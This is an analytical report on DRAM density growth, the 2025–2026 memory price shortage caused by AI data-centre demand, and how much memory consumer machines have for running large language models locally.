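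TechInsights has taken apart enough recent chips to test the claim about the last decade. This table gives measured densities in gigabits per square millimetre.

| Node | Approximate date | Samsung | SK hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 2017 | 0.189 | 0.191 | 0.167 |
| 1y | 2019 | 0.237 | 0.213 | 0.205 |
| 1z | 2020 | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.247 |
| 1a / 1α | from late 2020 | – | 0.304 | 0.315 |
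| 1b / 1β | from late 2022 | 0.436 | 0.421 | 0.435 |

The 1x and most 1y figures come from Choe, two of them worked out from a percentage gain. SK hynix's 1y figure comes from TechInsights' *Industry-leading DDR5 Technology*, and its 1a density is calculated from the die area in TechInsights' *SK Hynix D1a EUV 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM Transistor Characteristics*. The 1b figures are recalculated as capacity divided by area, because Choe counts 1,024 megabits to a gigabit for Samsung and SK hynix but apparently 1,000 for Micron. The table leaves out graphics memory. Choe lists one Samsung graphics chip at 0.332, which conflicts with TechInsights' later description of 0.315 as a record.

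From 1x to 1b, average density rose from 0.182 to 0.431 gigabits per square millimetre, or 1.24 doublings. The dates are rough, but if this took five to six years, density doubled every four to five years. Mixing phone and computer chips in the average doesn't explain the rise, because density also nearly doubled for the same kind of chip from the same company. SK hynix's 16-gigabit DDR5 chip shrank from 75.2 square millimetres on 1y to 38.0 on 1b.

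Testing the full decade requires a density figure for about 2014. An early chip from the Chinese maker CXMT, which started later than its rivals, can provide an estimate. Choe equates CXMT's first-generation chip, at 0.101 gigabits per square millimetre, with the leading makers' 2y node. *Debunking Myths About DRAM Market Trends* (Adrian, 2025) dates slightly coarser nodes to around 2014. If CXMT's chip is a fair stand-in for the leaders' density at that time, density rose more than fourfold by 2024, again doubling every four to five years.

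So the twofold claim looks too pessimistic for the newest chips. It is more accurate for the period from 1x to 1a, when density rose about 1.7 times. It may also describe the typical chip on sale better than the best one. Patel and colleagues note that 16-gigabit chips were still the most common eight years after they reached high volume. New nodes also spread slowly through factories. According to TrendForce's *SK hynix 1c DRAM Reportedly to Overtake 1b as Main Process* (2026), 1c made up only 13% of SK hynix's output in the second quarter of 2026, compared with roughly 16% at Samsung and 19% at Micron.

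Adrian argues that people see a stall because they plot density on a linear scale, where steady exponential growth looks flat for years and then shoots up. His logarithmic plot shows that prototype chips presented at a leading conference between 1999 and 2023 improved about tenfold every 11 years, which means doubling every 3.3 years. Products may not have improved at the same rate as these prototypes. The article also equates a doubling of chip capacity over eight years with growth of 32% a year, but growth at that rate would produce a ninefold increase, so its figures deserve some caution.

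Memory density looks likely to grow more slowly over the next few years. Tom's Hardware's *Micron details ambitious DRAM and NAND roadmap* reports that Micron expects its 1δ node to be about 25% denser than 1γ and to enter mass production in the second half of 2027. Micron was shipping 1β samples in November 2022, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DRAM's Moore's Law Is Still Going Strong* (2022), so the company is taking nearly five years to advance two nodes. Three 25% gains would roughly double density, which would take seven to eight years at that pace. Growth could be slower still, because the 25% figure is Micron's own forecast, and Micron advertised a 40% gain for 1α where TechInsights measured about 28%.

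### A smaller cell with an upright transistor

Engineers describe cell layouts in terms of F, the narrowest line a process can draw. DRAM has used a 6F² layout since 2007, in which each cell nominally takes up six squares of side F. A 4F² cell would measure 2F by 2F, the minimum for a flat grid because each line needs a gap of equal width beside it. It would be a third smaller than a 6F² cell, so 50% more cells would fit in the same area.

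To fit a transistor into that space, makers have to stand it upright. The bitline runs underneath, the capacitor sits on top, and current flows vertically between them. This vertical channel transistor is harder to manufacture than the flat kind.

The gain for the whole chip is smaller than 50%, because the surrounding circuits don't shrink with the cells. If the cells on Samsung's 1b chip became a third smaller and nothing else changed, its density would rise by only about 24%. Makers hope to recover more space by building the other circuits on a separate wafer and bonding it beneath the cells. Samsung claims this yields over 20% more chips per wafer, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT president says company's first 4F² DRAM will be a server DDR5*. However, makers must then process and bond a second wafer.

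Micron doesn't think the change is worthwhile. In October 2026 its technology chief, Scott DeBoer, called the advantage "a bit of a myth", according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron pulls the plug on future 4F² DRAM after two decades*. He argued that capacitor spacing sets the density and that a smaller transistor underneath doesn't let the capacitors move closer together. Choe's measurements give this some support. Six squares with sides of 12.5 nanometres, Samsung's F, would cover 938 square nanometres, but the actual 1b cell covers 1,230, so F² labels are a poor guide to real cell size. However, DeBoer has a commercial interest in defending Micron's choice, and the company's three main competitors are all still developing 4F².

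CXMT may provide the first commercial test of the 4F² layout. It plans to launch a server module using it by the end of 2026, but hasn't disclosed the module's capacity, density or node. The Korea Times' *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance* (2026) adds that export restrictions limit the company's access to EUV machines, giving it more reason than its rivals to change the layout. CXMT's fourth-generation chip holds 0.239 gigabits per square millimetre. Even a full 50% gain would raise that to only 0.36, below what the leading makers achieved with conventional 1b cells. A product on CXMT's newer fifth-generation process could do better.

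### Adding layers of cells

3D DRAM would lay each capacitor on its side and build many layers of cells on one chip. Makers could then increase density by adding layers, without shrinking each cell. Woo and colleagues explain that the design relaxes the limits on cell dimensions and eliminates row press, but row hammer remains. The transistor bodies also lose their electrical connection to the silicon below, so charge can build up in them and cause new leakage.

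The makers' plans as of late 2026 are mostly tentative:

| Maker | Next conventional node | 4F² cells | 3D DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 1d, reportedly second half of 2027 | Reportedly 2028, but now uncertain; no official date | Reportedly 2029–2030 |
| SK hynix | – | Reportedly 2028; no official date | Planned, no date |
| Micron | 1δ, second half of 2027 | Rejected | Two generations in development, no date |
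| CXMT | – | First product due by end of 2026 | – |

Wccftech's *Samsung targets late 2027 for 1d DRAM mass production* attributes the 1d date to unnamed sources. The 2028 date for Samsung's 4F² cells comes from an April 2026 Korean report relayed by TrendForce. Tom's Hardware says that, according to later reports, Samsung moved the vertical-transistor version into a separate project without a timeline. Samsung's 3D date and SK hynix's 4F² date come from a weaker source, Centrum.cz's *Micron považuje paměťovou buňku 4F² za mýtus, čínská CXMT letos spustí výrobu* (2026).

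These dates tend to slip. In October 2024, KED Global's *Samsung to unveil 400-layer bonding vertical NAND for AI servers by 2026* reported that Samsung would release 1d as early as the end of that year and DRAM with vertical transistors in 2027. 1d is now almost three years behind that date, and the vertical-transistor DRAM has no firm date. Even if 3D DRAM arrives around 2030, it will probably take years to spread, as 1c has.

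### Stacking finished chips

Makers already stack DRAM in another way, by putting several finished chips in one package. The Galaxy S10 phone had 8 or 12 chips in its memory package. HBM also typically uses 8 or 12, and makers plan stacks of 16 or more.

Stacking multiplies the capacity of a package but does little to reduce the cost per bit, because a stack of 12 chips still needs 12 chips' worth of silicon, plus the work of joining them. Patel and colleagues report that the vertical connections in HBM take up so much room that each chip is twice the size of an ordinary DDR chip with the same capacity. Faulty stacks raise the cost further, and a gigabyte of HBM cost at least three times as much as one of DDR5 in 2024. Stacking can therefore help when a device has no room for more memory packages, but it doesn't make a large amount of memory affordable.

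3D DRAM might, because a factory would make many layers of cells together on one wafer. Flash memory shows how much that can achieve.

### Why flash kept growing

Flash makers deposit a stack of layers and etch holes through it, forming a cell wherever a hole crosses a layer. They can raise density by adding layers. Around 2019, the densest chips that Choe lists had 64 layers and held 5.6 to 6.5 gigabits per square millimetre. In August 2026, Samsung announced a chip with more than 400 layers and said it was about 58% denser than the previous generation.

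Flash can also store several bits per cell by distinguishing several levels of charge. According to SK hynix, mainstream flash stores three bits per cell, while DRAM stores one. The company also says DRAM costs more than ten times as much per bit.

PC Watch reported that flash passed 10 gigabits per square millimetre at a major chip conference in 2021 and reached 37.6 at the 2026 conference. At that rate, flash density doubles about every 2.6 years, much faster than DRAM density. Intel's 64-layer flash had about 27 times the density of Samsung's 1y DRAM, while the 2026 flash chip has about 86 times the density of Samsung's 1b DRAM. The 2026 comparison somewhat overstates flash's lead, because conference chips may not be on sale yet.

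DRAM makers can't simply copy the method, because every cell in a 3D DRAM stack would need a capacitor that holds enough charge for a sense amplifier to read. A flash cell needs no separate capacitor because it traps its charge within the layers around the hole.

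## What a gigabyte of memory costs

The cost of making a gigabyte of memory is roughly the cost of processing a wafer divided by the number of gigabytes on it. If density rises by 25% and wafers cost the same, a gigabyte costs 20% less to make. If the new process also makes each wafer 10% more expensive, the saving shrinks to 12%. The price also includes the maker's profit, which depends on how much factory capacity exists, how many companies compete and how much memory customers want.

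In 2026 prices rose steeply even for chips that hadn't changed. Rojas (2026) reports in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* that the average price of an 8-gigabit chip of DDR4, the standard before DDR5, rose from $26 in September to $27.50 in October, the nineteenth monthly rise in a row. The market research firm TrendForce found that contract prices for DDR2, a standard from 2003, rose 55–60% in the second quarter. Popa (2026) explains in *The AI memory crisis just hit DDR2, a standard from 2003* that device makers were switching to older memory to cope with the shortage.

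Higher prices also accounted for nearly all the revenue growth across the whole DRAM market. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* cites estimates from another research firm, Counterpoint, that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while the number of bits shipped rose by only about 4% in the quarter.

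### The longest price record

John McCallum, a retired computer science professor, collected memory prices going back to 1957. Stanford DAM's *Memory Prices*, a dataset that David Shim maintains, continues his series. Since mid-2024, the dataset has used the price of the cheapest new consumer memory module on Amazon each month. McCallum's data and the continuation both give the lowest listed retail price per gigabyte, without adjusting for inflation.

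A series like this works well for measuring change over decades, when prices fall by factors of thousands or millions, but it is less reliable over a few years. Stanford DAM warns that the cheapest listing is often an old generation that sellers are clearing out, and that the switch from McCallum's figures to Amazon's may have caused a small step in the series. In vga1's forum thread about the data, *Historical memory prices 1960-2026*, one commenter noticed that the latest points on the main line were for DDR3, which is two generations behind, and that one point from 2025 was a 2-gigabyte stick. Such memory could not be used to build a machine for a large model. The dataset also lists prices by generation, which avoids this problem.

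The series leaves out some things that matter for the forecast. It covers modules that people install themselves, so it excludes the price of VRAM on graphics cards and unified memory in laptops. It also doesn't show how much memory people buy, because the size of the cheapest module in a given month is largely arbitrary.

### How quickly prices fell

Bergal (2020), writing for the research group AI Impacts, fitted exponential trends to McCallum's prices and to a second dataset from the analyst firm Objective Analysis. The halving times follow from the annual falls. For example, a fall of 15% a year gives a halving time of log(0.5) / log(0.85), or 4.3 years.

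| Dataset | Period | Fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCallum | 1957–2020 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| Objective Analysis | 1991–2019 | 33% | 1.7 years |
| McCallum | from 2010 | 15% | 4.3 years |
| Objective Analysis | from 2010 | 12% | 5.4 years |

The second dataset only weakly confirms the first. For *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, AI Impacts used a digitising tool to read the points off a graph in a blog post. Bergal hadn't checked where Objective Analysis got its figures and thought they might have come from McCallum.

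Price trends in both periods match the growth in density, which doubled about every 18 months in the early decades and every four to five years recently. Bergal suggested that denser chips could explain the falling prices but hadn't investigated this. The match makes it likely that density determines how fast prices fall over decades, while supply and demand can push prices well away from that trend for years at a time.

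Memory prices have risen since 2025. Tom's Hardware checked the Stanford data in August 2026 for *Scientist says RAM pricing has reverted to normalized 2007 levels* and found DDR5 at $11.41 to $13.28 per gigabyte. Memory last cost that much in 2008, or in 2011 after adjusting for inflation. The 2007 date in the headline comes from a separate comparison by Daniel Lemire, a software performance researcher. Before the AI boom, DDR5 cost about $2.50 to $3 per gigabyte, according to Znews' *AI đảo ngược 20 năm thành quả chỉ trong vài tháng*.

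A trend line from 2008 to August 2026 would therefore be almost flat, with no meaningful halving time. Ending the line just before the shortage gives a better idea of the underlying pace. In 2024 dollars, a gigabyte of DDR3 cost $11.85 in 2011. If DDR5 still cost $2.50 to $3 in 2025, the price had halved about once every six to seven years. That is slower than either of Bergal's fits from 2010, even though adjusting for inflation should make the fall look faster. Two points aren't enough to establish a trend in such a volatile price, but they give no reason to think that progress sped up after 2020.

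The price of old bargain memory followed a similar path. Commenters on the Stanford data read the lowest price for any kind of memory as $3.70 per gigabyte in October 2012 and about $5.38 in February 2026. If they read it correctly, the lowest price rose over those more than 13 years, before adjusting for inflation, and most of the 2026 increase came after February.

### How AI data centres caused a shortage

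AI data centres buy HBM for their accelerators and ordinary DRAM modules for their servers. Rojas cites a Micron executive's estimate that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM. The estimate is plausible, given the size of HBM chips and the silicon lost to faulty stacks.

Suppose a factory can make 100 million gigabytes of ordinary DRAM a year and moves 30% of its wafers to HBM. It then makes 70 million gigabytes of ordinary DRAM and 10 million of HBM. Its total output falls by 20% and its output of ordinary DRAM falls by 30%, although it processes as many wafers as before.

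Estimates of AI's share of memory output are large but hard to compare. Jacobs reports in *PC shipments could drop 20% by year's end* that the research firm IDC expected AI data centres to take 70% of high-end DRAM output in 2026. That figure covers only part of the DRAM market and depends on what counts as high-end. Woods and Wong (2026) report in *Massive demand from AI data centers drives up computer memory prices* that Steve Burke, who runs the hardware site GamersNexus, put the needs of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project alone at 40% of the world's supply. His estimate is of what the planned project would need, not what memory makers have delivered.

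Demand has also grown much faster than factories can increase output. Epoch AI estimates that the total HBM bandwidth shipped with AI chips grows by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 each year. Newer HBM has more bandwidth per gigabyte, so the number of gigabytes shipped has probably grown somewhat more slowly. Total memory output grows only about 20% a year, according to Znews.

Cloud companies, which compete with home buyers for memory, have kept buying despite the higher prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash would make up 47% of major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expected their total capital spending to grow by 50% in 2027. Together, these forecasts imply that spending on memory would more than double, while spending on everything else would fall by about 9%.

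Few companies can supply more memory. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron took 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. CXMT's share of the market has reached 10%, up 6 percentage points from a year earlier, according to Counterpoint. But Znews reports that modules with CXMT chips have also become more expensive, so the extra competition hasn't yet given consumers a cheap alternative.

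### Longer contracts

Memory makers have also started selling more of their output years in advance. They used to negotiate prices with customers mostly every quarter. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026) find in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* that makers of DRAM and flash now sign contracts lasting three to five years and allocate 50–70% of their output to their 5 to 16 largest customers.

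Those percentages partly reflect plans. Samsung intends to commit 60–70% of its capacity to long-term contracts. Micron's 16 agreements covered only 20% of its DRAM when it last reported, though it expects such agreements to bring in about half its revenue or more. Even so, long-term contracts already affect the market. TrendForce estimated on 1 December 2026 that their price caps applied to nearly half of DRAM purchases, according to 聯合新聞網.

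The caps protect large customers from some of the price increases. Consumers and small firms have no such protection and have to share whatever memory is left after the contracts are filled.

### Prices by late 2026

Prices rose fastest early in the year. TrendForce first forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM) would rise 55–60% in the first quarter, then raised its forecast to 90–95%. ConsumerAffairs reported that TrendForce expected a further 13–18% rise in the third quarter. In October, Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported a TrendForce forecast of 10–15% for the fourth quarter, and TrendForce kept that forecast in its 1 December update. It expected a rise of 15–20% with HBM included.

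These are some of the prices behind those percentages. The last column converts them to dollars per gigabyte.

| Date | Item | Price | Per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 64 GB DDR5 kit, average retail | $240 | $3.75 |
| October 2025 | 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, contract | $8.70 | $4.35 |
| August 2026 | Cheapest DDR5, retail | – | $11.41–13.28 |
| Third quarter 2026 | All DRAM, average selling price | $1.90 per gigabit | $15.20 |
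| September 2026 | 64 GB DDR5 kit, average retail | $1,300–1,400 | $20–22 |
| September 2026 | 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, contract | $48 | $24.00 |
| October 2026 | 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, average | $27.50 | $27.50 |

The kit prices come from Burke and colleagues, the cheapest retail price from Tom's Hardware, the DDR4 price from Rojas and the rest from TechRadar. The 2026 prices vary widely. The cheapest module in August cost about half as much per gigabyte as a DDR5 chip did on contract a month later. One likely reason is that shops were still selling stock they had bought earlier, since Stanford DAM notes that retail prices lag behind contract prices. The average selling price was also well below that contract price, possibly because of the caps in long-term contracts.

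For home users, the best guide is the price of ordinary memory kits. Burke and colleagues compared samples of listings from September 2025 and September 2026. The average price of a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit rose 363%, to 4.63 times its earlier level. Since log₂(4.63) is 2.2, a buyer with a fixed budget lost 2.2 doublings of memory in a year. Regaining them would take about nine years at the rate McCallum's prices fell after 2010, or 12 years at the slower rate in the Objective Analysis data.

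Larger amounts of memory became even less affordable. Burke and colleagues found 512 gigabytes of server-grade DDR5 for sale at $23,812, compared with $4,200 before the shortage. Even that much memory is slightly too little for the weights of Mistral Large 4, which occupy 567 gigabytes at 4 bits. The $23,812 price came from a third-party seller and may have been unusually high, but it gives an idea of what the memory alone could cost someone trying to run a trillion-weight model at home.

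Computer makers pay less than these retail prices, and memory is only part of what they buy. Gartner, another research firm, expected the combined price of DRAM and solid-state drives to rise about 130% by the end of 2026 compared with 2025. It expected average PC prices to rise only 17%, according to ConsumerAffairs. Memory made up about 16% of the cost of building a PC in 2025, and Gartner expected that share to reach 23%. Manufacturers can also keep prices down by installing less memory. Jacobs reports that some have gone back to 8 gigabytes.

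### The case that prices will fall again

Memory has gone through booms and busts before. High prices encourage every maker to build factories, the factories open at about the same time a few years later, and prices collapse. *Memory chip disaster* (Fortt, 2007) reported that DRAM prices were in "free-fall" in the second quarter of 2007. In the 2018 boom, memory for servers peaked at about $1 per gigabit. Before the current shortage, DRAM cost 20 to 30 cents per gigabit, according to Counterpoint. These figures suggest that prices fell by well over half after the 2018 peak, though they aren't for exactly the same products.

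TrendForce's main forecast, reported in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫*, is that contract prices for conventional DRAM will level off in the second half of 2027 and start falling in the first quarter of 2028. By then makers should have opened new factories and moved to denser processes. Consumer electronics companies are close to the highest prices they can afford, and TrendForce expects server shipments to grow more slowly in 2028, partly because data centres may not get enough electricity. In its pessimistic scenario for makers, server companies cut their orders and use up their stocks, and prices start falling in the fourth quarter of 2027.

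Makers may also have less reason to favour HBM than before. Counterpoint expects the price of HBM4, the newest kind, to approach $4 per gigabit, or $32 per gigabyte. The wafer capacity for one gigabyte of HBM could instead produce about three gigabytes of DDR5, worth $72 at September's contract price. If those figures are roughly right, makers now earn more per wafer from ordinary DRAM, and they should eventually shift production back to it. Server customers would probably get much of that memory first, since TrendForce attributes the third quarter's price rises mainly to extra server-module orders from North American cloud companies.

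### The case that the shortage will last

Memory makers expect the shortage to last much longer, according to Digitec's *Trendforce*. In late September, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that the market would be much tighter in the company's 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026, and that he couldn't predict when supply would catch up. SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030 because modern processes are complex and factories take a long time to build. According to Rojas, the consulting firm Deloitte doesn't expect meaningful new capacity until 2029 or 2030.

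Long-term contracts are the main reason to think this cycle differs from earlier ones. Burke and colleagues argue that memory makers are trying to eliminate periods of low prices. Samsung told investors that it hopes longer contracts will make its business more stable. Three- to five-year contracts that begin in 2026 will end between 2029 and 2031, so they could keep much of the supply unavailable to consumers until then.

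But contracts could also make consumer prices more volatile, because any unexpected change in supply falls on the smaller share of memory not under contract. If contracts commit 65 of every 100 gigabytes, a 10% rise or fall in output changes the amount left for everyone else by almost 30%. A glut could therefore still lower consumer prices even if the largest customers keep paying high ones.

### Weighing the dates

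The two sides disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. Digitec points out that TrendForce forecasts contract prices for conventional DRAM, while the makers talk about the whole market, including HBM. Prices can also stop rising while memory is still scarce. The makers spoke in September and October, before some of the signs of weaker demand that TrendForce cites. Even so, falling prices in early 2028 are hard to reconcile with Micron's claim that supply will be much tighter in its 2028 financial year than in 2026.

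Memory makers benefit when customers expect a long shortage, because it strengthens their position in price negotiations. Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* reports that Acer's chief executive, Jason Chen, has accused them of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins. Acer buys memory, so it has the opposite interest.

TrendForce doesn't have that conflict, but its forecasts have changed quickly. On 6 November it expected price increases to accelerate in the first quarter of 2027, according to TechRadar. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that twelve days later it forecast a 5–10% increase for that quarter, smaller than the previous quarter's, followed by 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two. By the end of the month it was forecasting that prices would fall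 in 2028. Retail prices also appeared to level off earlier in 2026. PC Gamer's *Relief that the worst is over or just the calm* covered reports of a plateau after prices had risen fourfold in under six months, but they were still climbing in September.

Even TrendForce's more hopeful forecast doesn't imply cheap memory in 2027. In late November it cut its forecast for 2027 DRAM revenue to $1.153 trillion, which is still 69% more than in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). If output grows by about 20%, the average price would be about 40% higher in 2027 than in 2026, although that average includes HBM.

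DDR5 kits would have to fall by 78% from their September 2026 price to return to their September 2025 price. TrendForce forecasts when contract prices will start falling, but not when they will have fallen that far, and Tom's Hardware expects consumers to wait at least several months after contract prices start falling to benefit. IDC thinks PC prices are unlikely to return to 2025 levels even as memory capacity expands over the next two years. The evidence suggests that memory prices will start falling around 2028, but they could easily take until 2030 or later to return fully to the old trend.

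## Memory capacity of consumer machines and the cost of accelerators

C is the memory inside one consumer machine, so the price of a gigabyte affects the forecast only by changing which machines people can buy. "Consumer hardware" can mean anything from an old gaming PC to a desktop that costs as much as a car, so the table divides it into four tiers. The last column gives the largest model that each tier can hold at 4 bits per weight.

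| Tier | Fast memory | Largest 4-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical gaming PC | 8 GB | about 7 billion weights |
| Best gaming card (Nvidia's RTX 5090) | 32 GB | about 40 billion |
| Top laptop (Apple's MacBook Pro) | 128 GB | about 220 billion |
| Largest unified-memory desktop (Apple's Mac Studio) | 512 GB | about 930 billion |

These sizes use Epoch AI's allowances for the KV cache and overhead, except in the first row, which uses a smaller cache because those allowances alone would fill the card. The Apple machines hold somewhat less in practice because the operating system and other programs share the same memory.

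The largest desktop has 64 times the memory of the typical gaming PC, a difference of six doublings. If memory doubled every five years, it would take 30 years for the typical gaming PC to hold a model that just fits on that desktop today. A forecast of when a model will run on consumer hardware is therefore of little use unless it specifies the tier of machine.

### The typical gaming PC

Valve, which runs the game store Steam, surveys its users' hardware every month. In November 2026 the most common amount of VRAM was 8 gigabytes, according to IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026). Most machines had more main memory than that (41% had 16 gigabytes and 37% had 32), but main memory is slower than VRAM.

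The survey is a poor guide to changes from one month to the next. These are the shares of machines with each amount of VRAM:

| Month | 8 GB | 12 GB | 16 GB | 24 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 35.0% | 19.3% | 6.8% | – |
| April 2026 | 26.8% | 13.5% | 23.5% | 6.2% (includes larger cards) |
| July 2026 | 25.3% | – | 25.9% | – |
| October 2026 | 26.9% | 12.9% | 26.4% | 5.4% |
| November 2026 | 35.0% | 20.8% | 17.1% | 2.3% |

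The first row comes from Club386's *Most Steam users switched to an 8GB GPU this month* (2025), the second from TweakTown's *Half of all PC gamers now have GPUs with more than 8GB* (2026) and the third from HotHardware. The October shares follow from the monthly changes that IT之家 lists.

If the last two rows were right, the share of machines with 16 gigabytes fell by more than a third in a month. IT之家 suggests that a new generation of mainstream cards was spreading, but the most common card, the RTX 5070, gained only 0.12 percentage points. DonanımHaber's *En popüler ekran kartları belli oldu* (2026) interprets the same figures as a loss of interest in 16-gigabyte cards. That is no more convincing, because people who lose interest in a card they own usually keep it in their computer.

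A change in how Steam detects or samples machines is more likely. PC Gamer (2026) reported early in the year that Valve had fixed an error in how the survey recorded VRAM on some cards. Valve also changed the survey to report the display adapter with the most VRAM when a machine has more than one. HotHardware suspected that a quirk of this kind explained the narrow lead of 16-gigabyte cards in July, because older and cheaper cards are usually the most common on Steam. TweakTown's *More PC gamers are using GPUs with 16GB of VRAM than 8GB* (2026) attributed that lead partly to better reporting of AMD's Radeon cards.

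Still, 8 gigabytes is a safe figure for this tier. Even in April, when the survey showed many more large cards than in November, only 49.95% of machines had more than 8 gigabytes, so the median machine had 8 gigabytes or less.

Eight gigabytes overtook 6 as the most common amount of graphics memory in November 2021, according to Club386, and was still the most common five years later. Cards with more memory did spread in that time. Those with 12 gigabytes had a 3% share in November 2021, while those with 12, 16 or 24 gigabytes had a combined share of 40% in November 2026.

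Club386 expected in 2025 that cards with 12 or 16 gigabytes would get cheaper as graphics memory prices fell, and that 8 gigabytes might be in its last generation at the top. The shortage removed the basis for that prediction. TweakTown reported in spring 2026 that cards had become more expensive and that some with more than 8 gigabytes were scarce. It also said that new AI methods for compressing game textures might keep 8-gigabyte cards viable for gaming for at least another generation, though these methods would not help anyone load a language model.

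Only 0.41% of Steam machines had the best card, the RTX 5090, in April 2026, according to The FPS Review's *Trends from the April 2026 Steam Hardware Survey* (2026).

### Apple's laptops and desktops

The MacBook Pro's maximum memory has stayed at 128 gigabytes since the M3 Max chip of November 2023, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*. Memory bandwidth rose from 400 gigabytes a second on that chip to 614 on the M5 Max of March 2026.

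The maximum memory of Apple's desktop grew much faster. Engadget's *How has Apple's Mac Studio changed over the years?* lists the Mac Studio's maximum as 128 gigabytes in March 2022, 192 in June 2023 and 512 in March 2025. That is two doublings in three years, while DRAM density takes four to five years to double once. Denser chips can't explain most of the increase. Apple put more memory into an expensive machine, which it can do quickly but can't keep doing at the same price.

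The shortage then reversed much of the gain. In March 2026 Apple stopped selling the 512-gigabyte version, and by May it had dropped the 256-gigabyte one, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026). Buyers of the top chip, the M3 Ultra, could then get only 96 gigabytes, half of what the top chip of 2023 had offered. A new Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra chip followed in August, but Apple didn't sell it with 512 gigabytes until late October.

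The price of that configuration had risen from $9,499 in 2025 to $22,299. Going from 96 to 512 gigabytes cost $4,000 on the older machine and $15,500 on the new one. The price per gigabyte of the upgrade therefore rose by a factor of 3.9, from $9.62 to $37.26 according to TechRadar. The retail price of a 32-gigabyte memory kit rose by a factor of 4.6 in the year to September 2026, so Apple seems to have passed on the higher cost of memory without increasing its markup.

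A $22,299 computer is a reasonable upper limit for consumer hardware, because anyone can order one from Apple's online store, it runs from a normal socket and it sits on a desk. Whether it is a consumer product is debatable. Engadget cites a report in The Information that business customers who wanted to run AI models locally had pushed Apple into the August release.

### A $10,000 budget, several cards and second-hand servers

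Progress looks worse when measured by how much memory a fixed budget buys than by the largest machine on sale. In March 2025, $10,000 was enough for a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes. In late 2026, the M5 Ultra model started at $5,499 and the upgrade to 256 gigabytes cost $4,400, according to Appleosophy's *Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM now available; starts at $22,299* (2026), for a total of $9,899. A $10,000 budget therefore bought half as much memory about a year and a half later, though the newer machine is faster.

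The 256-gigabyte machine is also better value. *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price* (Pandey, 2026) reports that two of them cost less than one with 512 gigabytes. A user can split a model across two machines by loading half its layers on each. The weights stay in place, and the first machine sends the second only its intermediate results, which are small. This combines the memory of both machines, but the model doesn't run twice as fast because, with one user, the machines mostly take turns.

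Three such machines would cost about $29,700 and have 768 gigabytes of memory, enough to run Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits, which needs 576 gigabytes including cache and overhead.

Graphics cards can share a model in the same way, but each has little memory. Four RTX 5090s have 128 gigabytes in total, as much as one MacBook Pro. Nvidia rates each card at 575 watts, so four can draw 2,300 watts, more than the 1,800 a standard American household circuit supplies. Mistral Large 4 would need all the memory of 18 of these cards.

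Second-hand servers used to be the obvious alternative to consumer machines and accelerators. A server with 32 memory slots and a 64-gigabyte module in each has 2,048 gigabytes, which is enough even for Kimi K3 at 4 bits. But many used servers take DDR4, and at October's average price of $27.50 for a one-gigabyte DDR4 chip, the chips alone for 576 gigabytes would cost about $15,800. Sellers can remove the memory modules and sell them separately, so whole servers are unlikely to stay cheap for long.

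Used accelerators are another possibility. Eight of Nvidia's A100 cards from 2020, with 80 gigabytes each, would hold Mistral Large 4, but they need a special server board, loud cooling and over 3,000 watts.

Someone with enough money and patience can therefore already run some of the largest open-weight models at home. But a single new machine from one of the four tiers is a better basis for C than these setups, because a buyer can reach any capacity by adding machines, and the forecast would then depend on the buyer's budget.

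### The best gaming card since 2013

Graphics cards have the longest record of the upper three tiers. The table below lists the Nvidia consumer card with the most memory at each step, with its launch specifications and price.

| Year | Card | Memory | Bus width | Memory chips | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | GTX Titan | 6 GB | 384 bits | 24 of 0.25 GB | $999 |
| 2015 | GTX Titan X | 12 GB | 384 bits | 24 of 0.5 GB | $999 |
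| 2017 | Titan Xp | 12 GB | 384 bits | 12 of 1 GB | $1,200 |
| 2018 | Titan RTX | 24 GB | 384 bits | 12 of 2 GB | $2,499 |
| 2020 | RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 384 bits | 24 of 1 GB | $1,499 |
| 2022 | RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 384 bits | 12 of 2 GB | $1,599 |
| 2025 | RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 512 bits | 16 of 2 GB | $1,999 |

Memory grew from 6 to 32 gigabytes in the 12 years between the first card and the last. That is 2.4 doublings, or one about every 4.9 years.

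The doubling time depends a good deal on which card the count starts from. Nvidia marketed the Titans partly to researchers, and leaving them out means starting with the GTX 780 Ti of late 2013, which had 3 gigabytes. That gives a doubling time of 3.3 years. Memory has grown by only a third in the six years since the Titan RTX, a pace at which doubling would take about 15 years. Most of the growth came early, and the slow recent pace looks more relevant to the next few years than the earlier, faster one.

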